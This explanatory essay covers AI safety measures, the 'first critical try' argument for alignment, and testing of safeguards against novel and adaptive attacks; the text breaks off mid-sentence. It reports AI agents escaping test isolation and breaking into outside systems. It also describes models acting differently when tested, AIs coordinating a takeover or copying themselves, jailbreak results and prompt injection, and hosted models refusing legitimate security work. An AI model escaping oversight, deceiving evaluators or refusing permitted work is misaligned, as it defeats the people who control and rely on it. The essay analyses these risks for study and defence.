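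The team measured the result with multiple-choice questions about harmless biology related to weapons. The original test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder test, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Their performance on unrelated subjects didn't suffer.

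The filtered models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as the defenses added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, so a company could remove that safeguard by accident when adapting a model to its own documents.

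This is the best published evidence that a safeguard can survive the release of weights, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used roughly 1/1,800 as much text as the models' original training. A government or a well-funded criminal group could run a far larger attack. The models were also small and much less capable than the best of the time, and the questions tested only knowledge, which is just part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

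A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it, and the filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but fine-tuning the model and then supplying the passage defeated every defense they tried. They note that an adversary who can already find the right passage may not need much help from the model. The ability to use supplied information could be useful in a hosted model, because the developer could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and open it only to people it trusts.

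The team also rewrote the sensitive papers to contain false biology and trained models on them, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn. Instead, the models often did better on the dangerous questions afterwards, perhaps because the false papers still taught them the vocabulary.

Other researchers have also tested filtering openly, but on smaller models. One group, using a method similar to that of O'Brien and colleagues, tested models of up to 500 million weights with no more than 500 steps of fine-tuning. Several leading developers had said by 2025 that they filter their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked, so outsiders can't tell whether it works in much larger models. Filtering is probably less suitable for hacking than for biology, because a model that is good at ordinary programming has already learned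 much of what an attacker needs.

### Open models in 2026

Most of the prominent open models have weaker protection than this. DeepSeek released the weights of a large model, V4-Pro, in 2026. In May, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) reported in *Security Stress Test* how well its safeguards resisted requests for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. The model refused every direct request. The FAR.AI team then tried three jailbreaks, which took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work, and each succeeded at least 98% of the time in every subject. The quickest, which someone had posted on social media for the previous DeepSeek model, worked without any changes. The jailbroken model remained almost as capable at biology, chemistry and coding.

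The team ran all its attacks through DeepSeek's own hosted service, so the test is better evidence of poor safeguards than of the effect of publishing weights. A hosted-only model can have equally weak safeguards, as Grok 4.5 did, but its developer can still fix every copy.

Open models vary a good deal in how well they resist jailbreaks. Ubicloud, a cloud company, ran standard safety tests on three of them in 2026 alongside the hosted Claude Opus 4.8. On resisting known jailbreaks, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude's perfect score, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 99.5 out of 100, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 93.5. DeepSeek's score is hard to reconcile with FAR.AI's results unless the standard attacks were much weaker than the ones FAR.AI chose. Ubicloud didn't retrain the models either, so even a perfect score is little evidence of how a model would behave after someone retrained it.

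Open models have advantages. Researchers can examine the inside of a published model, which they usually can't do with a hosted one, and they don't need the developer's permission. O'Brien and colleagues released their own models and data so that others could check the work and build on it. Openness also keeps a few companies from controlling who may use AI and for what. Publication also protects users, because nobody can take away a copy they hold. A security team that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight in June, but a team running an open model would have kept working.

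Hosted models sometimes refuse legitimate security work, as defenders complained after Fable 5 returned. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* reports that an August version of the DeepSeek model refused none of 840 tasks involving real software vulnerabilities, and cost half as much per success as the highest-scoring model in the test. Fireworks sells access to the model and so has a reason to praise it, but a low price and few refusals would help any defender with a small budget, and would help a criminal just as much.

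Outside scrutiny does less to make already released models safer. When an outsider finds a flaw, the developer can fix it in the next version, and careful users will switch. DeepSeek apparently didn't fix a jailbreak that was already public. The case for openness is strongest when a model's abilities are modest or already widely available, because publishing the model then helps researchers and defenders a lot and adversaries little. It is weakest when a model can do serious harm in a way no earlier public model could.

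Other companies' open releases also limit what a cautious developer can achieve by keeping its models hosted. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open models usually trail hosted ones by six to twelve months. If that holds, keeping a dangerous ability on a hosted model only delays its spread, but defenders can use the delay. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window" and says defenders should fix their weaknesses before strong hacking abilities become widely available.

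### Committing in stages

A developer can also widen a model's use gradually, expanding it only after learning something from the narrower use. OpenAI set out rules of this kind on November 18, 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The rules were partly a response to the July incident in which OpenAI's models got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

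OpenAI's safety rules divide a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's staff and release to the public, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to a wider stage.

During research, the model has no internet connection. OpenAI says it can't yet rely on a model's alignment alone to prevent harm, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. Once staff start using the model in their work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and tests beforehand whether the model tries to get around restrictions. Public release brings in people who want to misuse the model, so OpenAI adds more tests, including outside ones for its most capable models, and after release looks for patterns of abuse across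 accounts.

OpenAI learns something at each stage while it can still pull back, as it should under the theory of option value. Employees' use of a model at work may show how it behaves with access to real systems, but it won't show what thousands of hostile strangers would try. The reviews are also internal. A company safety group may examine the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but no outsider has to agree before a model moves to the next stage.

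Pulling back a model also requires a way to stop it quickly. On September 20, an AI agent in training got past its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But the agent kept running for two and a half hours, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated.

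OpenAI has since built a central stopping system, which it describes in *Control Room*. Every research job needs permission for each request it sends to a model, and once someone orders a halt, the output stops within 35 seconds. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the models stop by default if the system breaks down or somebody tampers with it. This is a sensible precaution against a model that might try to disable the system. The system covers research on all of OpenAI's most advanced models, while the company's public services have separate arrangements.

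The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop. In September, most of the delay came between the alert and that order, so a faster switch would have helped only if someone had used it sooner. Monitors can now halt some jobs without waiting for a person, which should help more than a faster switch. Even an instant halt can't recall what a model has already sent out. Little is lost if that is a question to a chatbot, but sending out a copy of the model's weights would be as irreversible as any other theft.

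OpenAI wants to treat further training as a commitment too. In September it proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to document a leading model's safety before continuing to train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually be as rigorous as the safety arguments required in aviation and nuclear power, but admits that it isn't yet.

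*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that includes a "speed limit" on AI systems that build better AI systems. A company with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help develop the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

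The proposal makes sense as a way to keep a choice open. A developer can switch off a faulty model, but if that model has already written training code or chosen data for its successor, the fault may persist in the successor. The longer the chain of models, the harder it is to find everything the first one influenced. Waiting gives people time to look for faults before they spread, provided they use that time to test the model.

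Anthropic has started with a voluntary 14-day wait, which Amodei says could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. More than 100 staff are moving to safety work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

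A voluntary wait lasts only as long as the company wants it to. After Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026) questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The November proposal partly addresses this by calling for a law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a deeper criticism, that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If that is wrong, waiting a few months will not be enough.

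Even if Amodei is right, 14 days looks short. Anthropic took longer than that to repair Fable 5 and bring it back, even though it knew which technique to block. OpenAI began responding to the Hugging Face break-in on July 5 and published its findings 52 days later, on August 26. A 14-day wait would have ended long before then, and a 60-day wait would have left about a week to act on the findings.

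## The argument that alignment must succeed on the first critical try

Waiting periods and off switches help only while people can still use them. A developer that lost control of a very powerful AI would have no chance to apply what it had learned, and some writers think this is the main reason aligning such an AI is hard. In their argument, the adversary is the model itself, or several models together, and running the model is a critical try, meaning an attempt whose failure would prevent another.

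The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In June 2022 he published a list of reasons to expect that powerful AI would kill everyone. One reason was that developers can gather plenty of information from weaker systems, but with stronger ones "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors". He thought that if people could go back four years after every disaster and try again, they would know within a century which ideas worked. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, quotes this passage and separates several claims that people tend to confuse with one another.

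### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. At some point an AI, or a group of AIs, will be able to disempower humanity permanently if it tries.
2. Developers can safely test their alignment methods only on AIs that have not reached that point.
3. Conditions after that point will differ from the tests in ways that matter.
4. Methods often fail when people first rely on them in new conditions.
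5. Developers therefore need methods that succeed the first time, without a failure under the real conditions to correct them by.

The conclusion is that alignment must succeed on the first critical try, which leaves open how hard that is. Carlsmith points out that sipping from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since a drinker who was wrong about poison could not learn from the mistake, yet nobody worries because the water is almost certainly fine. The argument is reason for alarm only if premises 3 and 4 are strong enough to make failure likely.

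One reader of Yudkowsky's later work asked whether the label "first critical try" adds anything, because every extinction is irreversible. It does, because people facing extinction may still have time to fail and try again. If they can send one mission to stop an approaching asteroid, watch it fail and send a better one, they face a deadline, but no single mission is a critical try. Launching a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) is different because the launch itself could stop people from launching a better one.

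Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026) because he thought AI companies and many safety researchers kept misreading "one try" to mean that an AI would win instantly, or that nobody should bother to experiment on weaker AIs. He accused them of misunderstanding on purpose and suggested the name "Irretrievability Problem" because it would be harder to twist. The confusion may have a more innocent cause, since, as a reader noted, "one-shot" in machine learning already describes a model that learns a task from a single example.

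### Two space probes and a line of forts

Yudkowsky bases the essay on three historical failures. The first is Viking 1, a Mars lander that NASA had equipped to receive new software by radio in case something went wrong. The lander worked for six years before its battery began to fail. On November 11, 1982, engineers sent an update to keep the battery from draining too far, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing but never regained contact.

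Yudkowsky argues that being able to repair an unreachable system remotely does not make it safe. The repair channel helps, but it can also break, and then the system is out of reach again. Readers wondered why NASA had not caught the mistake in Viking 1's update by testing it on a replica. One replied that the engineers were short of time because a complete discharge ruins that type of battery. Better testing might well have prevented the loss, so Viking 1 is good evidence that repairs can destroy the means of repair, but weaker evidence that such errors are unavoidable.

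NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators think a valve probably leaked small amounts of fuel and oxidizer, which collected in the feed lines during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, tested this one on the ground, and understood the relevant science, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky uses the case to argue that experience and good theory can bring a new project close to success and still not be enough. He adds that nobody understands the inside of an AI model nearly as well as NASA understood a fuel line.

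His third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. French commanders left the Ardennes forest lightly defended because they expected an army to need at least three days to cross it, and probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans crossed it faster than that, and France fell. France could survive losing most of the battles in the war, but Yudkowsky argues that it had only one try at the war as a whole. He considers it a fallacy to infer that a large project allows many tries because its parts do.

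Readers objected most to this example. One, citing the historian Bret Devereaux and a history forum, explained that the Line was supposed to push a German attack north into Belgium, where the French field army would meet it. The forts did this, and France lost because its army lost the battle that followed. Another reader said that German glider troops had captured the Line's strongest fort, Eben-Emael, but Eben-Emael was a Belgian fortress outside the Line.

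The correction changes what failed, but most of the lesson still holds. France had planned for one kind of war and the Germans chose another route, even though some of France's own war games had suggested that they could come through the Ardennes. The corrected version may be more useful to AI developers, because an adversary can go around a safeguard that works perfectly. Yudkowsky's argument needs a more final defeat, though, since Allied armies freed France four years later and humanity has no allies who could do the same.

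### Whether AIs could gain that much power

The first premise is a prediction, and people can partly control whether it comes true. Carlsmith calls the ability to kill or disempower all humans a "decisive strategic advantage" and distinguishes four ways AIs might gain one.

| Kind of advantage | What it means | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single AI |
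| Coordinated | A group of AIs could take over by working together, and is able to do so | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and block coordination between them |
| Short-term correlated | Humans would lose power if many AIs sought it within a short time, even separately | Hardest to prevent, since blocking coordination is not enough |
| Long-term correlated | The same, but over a longer time | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

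Carlsmith thinks it plausible that people could keep any single AI from reaching the first kind, and wants them to try. But the obvious way to restrain one superintelligent AI is to use others. A company might need one to defend its network against another, and a third to check work that no human can follow. Before long, the AIs together would have enough power to take over if they cooperated. He suggests relying where possible on software that doesn't act as an agent, tools whose properties humans can verify, and technology that favors defenders. People could also deny the AIs private channels for making plans. That might work for AIs somewhat smarter than humans, but he doubts it would work against much smarter ones. If development continues unabated, he expects some group of AIs to have a coordinated advantage eventually.

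AIs could also act at the same time without planning to. A war or natural disaster might give many of them a good opportunity at once, or the first to rebel might prompt the rest to follow. If two AIs escape human control within days of each other, people may have to face both at once, whereas with six months between the escapes, they may have dealt with the first AI before the second escapes.

Yudkowsky argues that schemes involving several AIs must also work on the first critical try. If rival AIs are supposed to keep one another in check and fail to, everyone dies and nobody can try a different arrangement. He also expects superintelligent AIs to strike bargains with one another that leave humans out. His first point is sound, since relying on a balance of power is as much a critical try as relying on one AI's good intentions. But the two may not be equally risky, because a coordinated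 takeover requires every AI in a large enough group to choose it, rather than just one.

The argument also depends on how often misaligned AIs seek power, which is an open question. An AI that cheats on its tasks or misunderstands them is misaligned, but unless it also seeks power, people may be able to survive its failures and fix them. A reader of Carlsmith's post raised the more pessimistic objection that humans could lose control before any AI was able to seize it, because growing AI capability may itself work against meaningful human control. There might then be no single moment that anyone would recognize as the critical try.

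Carlsmith's cases may have no clear moment either. An AI's chance of succeeding at a takeover, if it attempted one, could rise from negligible to small to large over successive models, so developers might pass the point described in the first premise without knowing it.

### Learning from failures that people survive

Most of the published disagreement is about how much developers can learn before the first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that there will be a critical try, but objects that Yudkowsky often slides from that claim to a second one, that earlier experiments and failures teach nothing about alignment. Christiano writes that researchers can already deliberately build small models that show alignment failures, and can measure how far they are from understanding what happens inside a model.

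Christiano sees a different danger, which is that a company can probably sell valuable AI products without having solved alignment. Engineers normally have to solve a problem because their product doesn't work until they do. Here, nothing forces the company to stop, and it can't clearly tell which experiments resemble the real case. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

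Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, complained at the time that talk of a first critical try plays down trial and error on weaker systems. He restated his view in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, arguing that each level of capability carries some chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe, and that this chance depends heavily on what people did with the weaker AIs before it. People can study how those AIs fail, strengthen the world's defenses, and get the AIs to do useful alignment research. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker AIs, how well they use the time, and how closely those AIs resemble the later ones.

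The safety rules that OpenAI wrote partly in response to the Hugging Face break-in are an example of learning from a failure that people survived.

Oliver Habryka, who had collected the critics' remarks in the same discussion, answered that they misdescribe the argument, which is compatible with experimenting as much as possible before the critical try. Another reader compared the critics to someone who, when asked whether an artist will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, replies that selling paintings brings in money. Yudkowsky makes the same reply in the essay. He writes that NASA learned a great deal from earlier probes, without which the Mars Observer would have failed sooner, but still had not learned enough to prevent the failure.

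Yudkowsky's defenders are mostly right about what he claimed. His 2022 list allowed that weaker systems provide all sorts of information, so Christiano overstated the second claim. But Marks has a good answer on the substance. He accepted that preparation could fall short and asked why Yudkowsky expects it to fall so far short, which the three stories about spacecraft and forts do not explain. Both sides agree that the question is whether preparation will be enough, but neither has measured how much is enough.

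Using weaker AIs for alignment research raises the same question. Christiano expects AIs to speed up this research considerably before any of them is catastrophically dangerous. A reader who found the essay persuasive was surprised that it didn't discuss this plan, since many thoughtful optimists depend on it. The reader suggested that a pessimist might answer that research that makes AIs more capable may be easier to automate than research that makes them safe, so a company would need the restraint to hold back. A pessimist might also say that an AI good enough to solve alignment would have to be well aligned already. If so, the critical try comes when people start to rely on research they can't fully check, which is earlier than they expect.

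### How different the critical try would be

Yudkowsky's simplest argument for the third premise concerns trust. Nobody can find out whether a person would be honest with a billion dollars by lending that person ten. Even a thief would return the ten, because stealing it isn't worth the trouble. An AI that can't win a fight with humanity has a similar reason to behave well, whatever it wants, so its good behavior is weak evidence about what it would do if it could win. (Experiments on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested belong with the methods for testing them.)

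Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offered a more careful version in the comments. He treats being "first" as a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit meets a vacuum and weightlessness that no earlier rocket has met. If ten identical capsules have already carried astronauts to the space station and back, the eleventh differs only in who is aboard. He then lists ways in which a powerful AI would be nearer to the first case:

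- Its developers will probably have changed several parts of the design and training at once, as they do with most new models.
- It may be able to tell whether it is really running a company's research or only taking a test that imitates this.
- Even if it doesn't set out to behave differently, it may change its mind after long exchanges with thousands of copies of itself about ideas that never came up in testing.

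He considers the second a huge difference from ordinary engineering. A crash-test dummy can stand in for a driver because a car cannot detect which one it carries.

Christiano doubts such a leap will happen. Developers train models continuously as they become more capable, so no method has to carry over from a weak AI to an extremely strong one in a single step. He also rejects the idea that the worst problems will stay hidden until it is too late. Researchers can study deception in weak models, for instance. They lose if they can't solve it, but solving it would let them look for any problems that deception would have concealed.

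Recent experience partly supports him. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that progress has been more incremental than some people feared, and that researchers have been able to improve their methods as several companies released successive versions. That record makes a sudden jump between models less likely, but it includes no case of an AI that could have taken over and chose not to.

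Small steps also help only if each one reveals something about the next. One reader gave the example of physicists who fear that a nuclear bomb of a certain size would ignite the atmosphere. Setting off a bomb a tenth as large, then repeatedly doubling the size, would not reassure them much, because if there is a threshold, every test below it looks safe. Yudkowsky makes a related point about speed, noting that the German army crossed the French border one battalion after another, but too quickly for the French to rebuild their defenses in between.

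The bomb comparison is fair only if the danger starts at a threshold and gives no earlier sign. But AI models far too weak to take over have already given signs of danger by working around safeguards and breaking into outside systems. The most important problem may still be a behavior that an AI has reason to show only when it expects a takeover to succeed, and the signs so far can't rule that out.

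### Engineering that worked the first time

Some projects succeed on the first try. Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example and attributes its success to earlier work in settings similar enough to the real one that NASA could be reasonably confident. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible*, a post on the same forum, adds that engineers don't need to build a bridge a hundred times to know that it will stand. Before setting off an atomic bomb, the physicists of the Manhattan Project also calculated that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The post suggests that limits proved on a weaker AI often hold for a stronger one. For example, AlphaGo became far better than any human at the board game Go but still couldn't play chess.

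In each example, the engineers had a theory that covered the case and could check it piece by piece. AlphaGo's designers had an even easier job, because their program could only choose moves. A reader replied that developers intend the AI in question to be general, and that failed space probes show how often well-funded projects go wrong even with brilliant people working on them.

Yudkowsky also explains the successes, arguing that good engineers choose problems they already know how to solve. An aerospace engineer asked to use NASA's methods to build a contagious virus that reverses aging would refuse, because those methods start from a design that ought to work and then remove the surprises. Nobody has such a design for the virus. He thinks nobody has one for a safe superintelligence either, and compares AI developers to alchemists, who knew many recipes that worked without knowing why.

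Checking each part of a system separately also has limits. *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* describes a workshop exercise in which participants place a cup on the floor to catch a metal ball that rolls down a toy ramp. They may measure anything, roll the ball and stop it at the bottom of the ramp, or throw it through the air, but they get only one complete run. Most miss, although school physics covers every part of the problem. A few succeed through skill and not just luck.

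Both sides of the debate chose their own examples of famous failures and successes, so those lists can't show how often new projects fail in general. A former aerospace engineer came closest to providing a rate by looking at cubesats, small satellites that universities and companies build from standard parts. Until about 2009, around half of those that reached space never made contact or went silent within days. The figure later fell to roughly 20%. The engineer credits this partly to companies that launched many copies of one design, and partly to new teams that bought parts which had already flown. A team could therefore benefit from failures on other people's missions. The decline supports Marks's view that lessons carry over when the old system closely resembles the new one, and the earlier rate shows how often beginners can fail.

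A good theory doesn't help if the people in charge disregard it. According to a reader who knows Russian nuclear engineering, at least two people had calculated in classified reports how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. The authorities thought the technical fix too expensive and relied on a rule in the manual, but the control room didn't display the number operators needed to follow it. Kokotajlo fears similar decisions at AI companies, which are competing with one another and may not be willing to pause for more than a month. In several of his group's war games, the AIs told their companies that they couldn't reliably align the next model, and the people playing the chief executives went ahead anyway.

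### More than one critical try

The danger may not end when the first critical try succeeds, since the developer may then build a stronger AI that could take over in ways its predecessor could not. Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help build the next, and an aligned AI may still make a mistake about its successor.

If the risk on try number *i* is *pᵢ*, given that all the earlier tries succeeded, the chance of surviving *n* tries is

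(1 − *p₁*) × (1 − *p₂*) × … × (1 − *pₙ*).

Someone who takes a 1% risk of failure 50 times has only about a 60% chance of avoiding failure every time. At 0.1% per try the chance is about 95%, and at 5% it is about 8%.

These figures assume that the risk stays the same from one try to the next, which it might not. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an alignment method always carries over to stronger AIs, and a 10% chance that it is flawed and fails on one try in ten. The risk on the first try is again 1%, but the chance of surviving all 50 tries is now about 90%, because each success is evidence that the method isn't flawed. Learning can have a similar effect. If people halve the risk after every try, starting from 1%, they have about a 98% chance of surviving however many tries follow.

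Another comment pointed out that even if the risk falls with each try, it may not fall fast enough. If the risk is 1/2 on the first try, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on, the chance of surviving *n* tries is 1/(*n* + 1), which shrinks towards zero. To avoid this, either the risk must fall faster or the tries must end. Marks expects them to end once people have handed over to AIs that can deal with later generations properly, and Yudkowsky agrees that an AI above some level could easily align its successor.

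Multiplying probabilities can also mislead. *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, written as a dialogue, raises the worry that the critical-try argument makes success look improbable by listing many things that all have to go right. Suppose the true chance of some outcome is 90%, and somebody splits it into 24 steps and gives each a seemingly generous 95%. The product is only 29%. To reach 90%, each step would need to be about 99.6% likely, and few people are comfortable with numbers so close to certainty. Estimating the total risk directly as well, and asking why the two answers differ, is therefore a useful check.

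Kokotajlo puts the chance of failure at about a third if there were a single critical try, run by people with the usual amount of optimism. At those odds, the chance that at least one of two independent tries fails would be 56%. After allowing for secrecy, poor understanding and competition between companies, he estimates an 80% or 90% chance of failure if the companies race ahead as planned. His overall estimate is lower because governments might agree on better rules. All of these figures rest on one informed person's judgment.

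The number of critical tries is also partly a matter of choice. Kokotajlo suggests making some of them no longer first, by testing in conditions very close to real use, or no longer critical, by adding layers of monitoring and protection so that people survive a mistake. The second approach depends on the layers not failing for the same reason. Every alignment technique may fail under some conditions, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether these failures are shared or independent. Better tools for seeing inside a model could also catch a dangerous AI in time, but one reader doubted that the company would then stop, because it would fear a competitor catching up.

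### Whether the AI also has only one try

One reader of the essay asked whether the argument also applies to the AI. An AI that attempts a takeover and fails may be shut down, and its failure would put people on guard. It also can't rehearse taking over a real civilization, and human society is complicated and often irrational.

An AI that has a poor chance of succeeding against its developers has some reason to wait or cooperate, and defenders can strengthen that reason by making failure more likely. An AI that expects to be replaced soon might prefer to act early despite poor odds. That would be dangerous, but it could also give people the kind of survivable failure they learn most from.

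Having only one try at a takeover doesn't mean an AI would probably fail. Both sides in a war may have only one try, and in 1940 the German plan worked. Someone playing a single game of chess against a baby also has only one try but would win, and Yudkowsky's side expects the gap between a superintelligence and humanity to be about that wide. This comparison assumes a great deal about the first AI to attempt a takeover, which might be only a little better than people at planning and worse at some other things. Chess, unlike a takeover, also has fixed rules that a player can study in advance.

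The two sides' positions are also asymmetrical. A failed attempt stops at most one AI, and others may try later. Suppose ten AIs make separate attempts, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If people learn enough from each failure to halve the next AI's chance, the total falls to about 19%. The risk therefore depends heavily on what people do after the first failure, and they might do little. A company could treat an escaped model as an ordinary security problem and patch the hole, while later models learn from accounts of what went wrong.

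Even a single AI may have more than one try if nobody notices the first. It could quietly copy itself to other computers and start again with another plan. An AI's attempt could also fail and still be disastrous for humans, since it could kill a great many people and then be unable to keep itself running.

### Which premises need evidence

The second premise is nearly true by definition. If failing with a certain kind of AI would disempower everyone, nobody can use such failures for practice. The step to the conclusion is also conceptual, as is the point that a project can be a single try even though its parts are not. Christiano, Carlsmith and Marks accept all of this, so more examples will not change their minds.

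The first premise is a forecast about what AIs will be able to do and how much power people will give them. Better defenses or a decision not to build such AIs could make it false, at least for a while.

Most of the disagreement about how large the risk is concerns the third and fourth premises, which both depend on how well lessons transfer from weaker AIs to stronger ones. Developers could gather some evidence on this now by writing down, before they train a new model, which of their existing methods they expect to work on it without changes, and afterwards publishing how many did. A reader familiar with research on forecasting said it would matter a great deal if safety staff at the leading companies believed they could learn much from one model about the next. A written record of predictions would be better evidence than their beliefs.

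An alignment method that had worked unchanged on ten successive models would deserve some confidence on the eleventh, but less if the eleventh were the first model likely to win if it turned against its developers.

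## Novel attacks, adaptive attacks and how each is tested

Researchers can test how well a safeguard generalizes to attacks it hasn't met when the attacker is a person. They can train the safeguard on some attacks and test it on others, or pay people to devise attacks against it. They can't yet test how well an alignment method generalizes to an AI that could take over.

A novel attack falls outside the classes the builders prepared for, so whether an attack is novel depends on what the defender has seen before. An adaptive attack is tuned to one particular safeguard, using what the attacker has learned about the defense. It may belong to an old class or a new one.

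### Each kind without the other

Jailbreaks that circulate online can be novel without being adaptive. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) orders 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 by date. Part of this traffic is simulated, because the team used votes on a website to estimate how popular some jailbreaks were. They trained a detector on the first month and didn't update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Nobody had tuned those jailbreaks to the detector, because it didn't exist when people wrote them.

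An attack can be adaptive without being novel. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned attacks to 12 published defenses and broke most of them. When they reviewed the attacks from their automated search, they noticed no strategy that was completely new to the research literature or the internet. The search had succeeded by fitting familiar ideas to each defense.

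A classifier trained on every known class of attack may still miss a known attack that someone has adapted to evade it. Keeping the classifier's workings secret doesn't help against a new attack whose inventor never knew the classifier existed. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) treats these as separate weaknesses and recommends testing for both before deployment.

### Degrees of novelty

The least novel attack is a known one in new wording. The new wording may hardly matter once a detector has seen examples of that class of attack, as Akhi (2026) found for prompt injection in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions into the text a model reads, often in a document or email, and the model follows them instead of the application developer's instructions. The adversary may therefore be an outsider and not the model's user. After Akhi's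 detector had seen 24 examples from two classes of attack, it caught every attack in those classes that Akhi had built from different templates.

A new combination of known techniques is harder to recognize. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) treats each jailbreak method as a set of simpler operations, so an unfamiliar method can be a new arrangement of partly familiar pieces. The researchers trained a model on two or three of five published methods and tested it on the rest. Protection against the remaining methods depended on which ones were used in training, with one pair giving strong protection and another giving much less.

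The most novel attacks belong to a class that the safeguard has never met. Classes have no natural boundaries, so a researcher who counts all attacks in disguised text as one class will report fewer new classes than one who counts each disguise separately. An attack that is new to one safeguard may also be familiar to another. Akhi's detector caught only 18% of attacks in disguised text when Akhi excluded that class from its training data. ProtectAI v2, an older public detector, caught all 300 of them, probably because its makers had trained it on something similar.

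### Holding out a class of attack

Researchers can simulate a new class of attack by sorting known attacks into classes, training a safeguard on some classes and testing it on the others. The method comes from image recognition, where an attacker alters a picture so that a program mislabels it but a person still sees the same object. The leading defense was adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers for the altered pictures. Most researchers then tested the model on the same kind of attack they had trained it on, usually a tiny change to each pixel.

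Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, thought this unrealistic, citing online advertisers, who defeat ad blockers that have learned only from the previous generation of ads. The team assembled eight attacks, including four new ones, some of which imitated fog or falling snow. They trained 48 models against these attacks. Two of the eight make small changes to pixels, and the team used the other six as a benchmark for models trained only on those two.

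Their score compares a model with one that knew what was coming. For one attack, at six strengths, it is

100 × (*a₁* + … + *a₆*) / (*b₁* + … + *b₆*),

where *aₖ* is the model's accuracy at strength *k*, and *bₖ* is the best accuracy the team could reach by training on that very attack. A score near 100 means that the model does about as well as if its developers had foreseen the attack. The team used six strengths because a model can look safe against a weak version of an attack and then fail against a stronger one.

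An ordinary model averaged 14 on the six held-out attacks, and the best model trained on only one kind of pixel change averaged 51. Models trained on the attack they were tested against scored above 80, and often above 90. Kang and colleagues say existing defenses give little robustness to unforeseen attacks. That is somewhat harsh given the rise from 14 to 51, but training on both kinds of pixel change took twice as much computation and raised the average by only 0.2.

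Training models on stronger versions of the most popular attack raised their score against that attack from 72 to 88, but lowered their average score against the held-out attacks from 42 to 32. A developer who tested only against the familiar attack would have seen steady improvement.

### A bound on what a new attack can add

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when a developer can expect protection against one set of attacks to extend to a larger set that contains the first. The source, *S*, is the set of attacks the model trains on, and the target, *T*, is the larger set it meets later.

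Let *L*(*S*) be the model's average loss (a measure of its errors) when the adversary picks the worst alteration in *S* for each picture, and let *L*(*T*) be the same for *T*. The developer can estimate *L*(*S*) and wants to know how much larger *L*(*T*) could be. The answer depends on the model's features, the numbers by which it represents a picture internally. The variation *V*(*T*) is the greatest distance between the features of any two versions of a picture that the adversary could choose from *T*, averaged over all pictures. The researchers prove that

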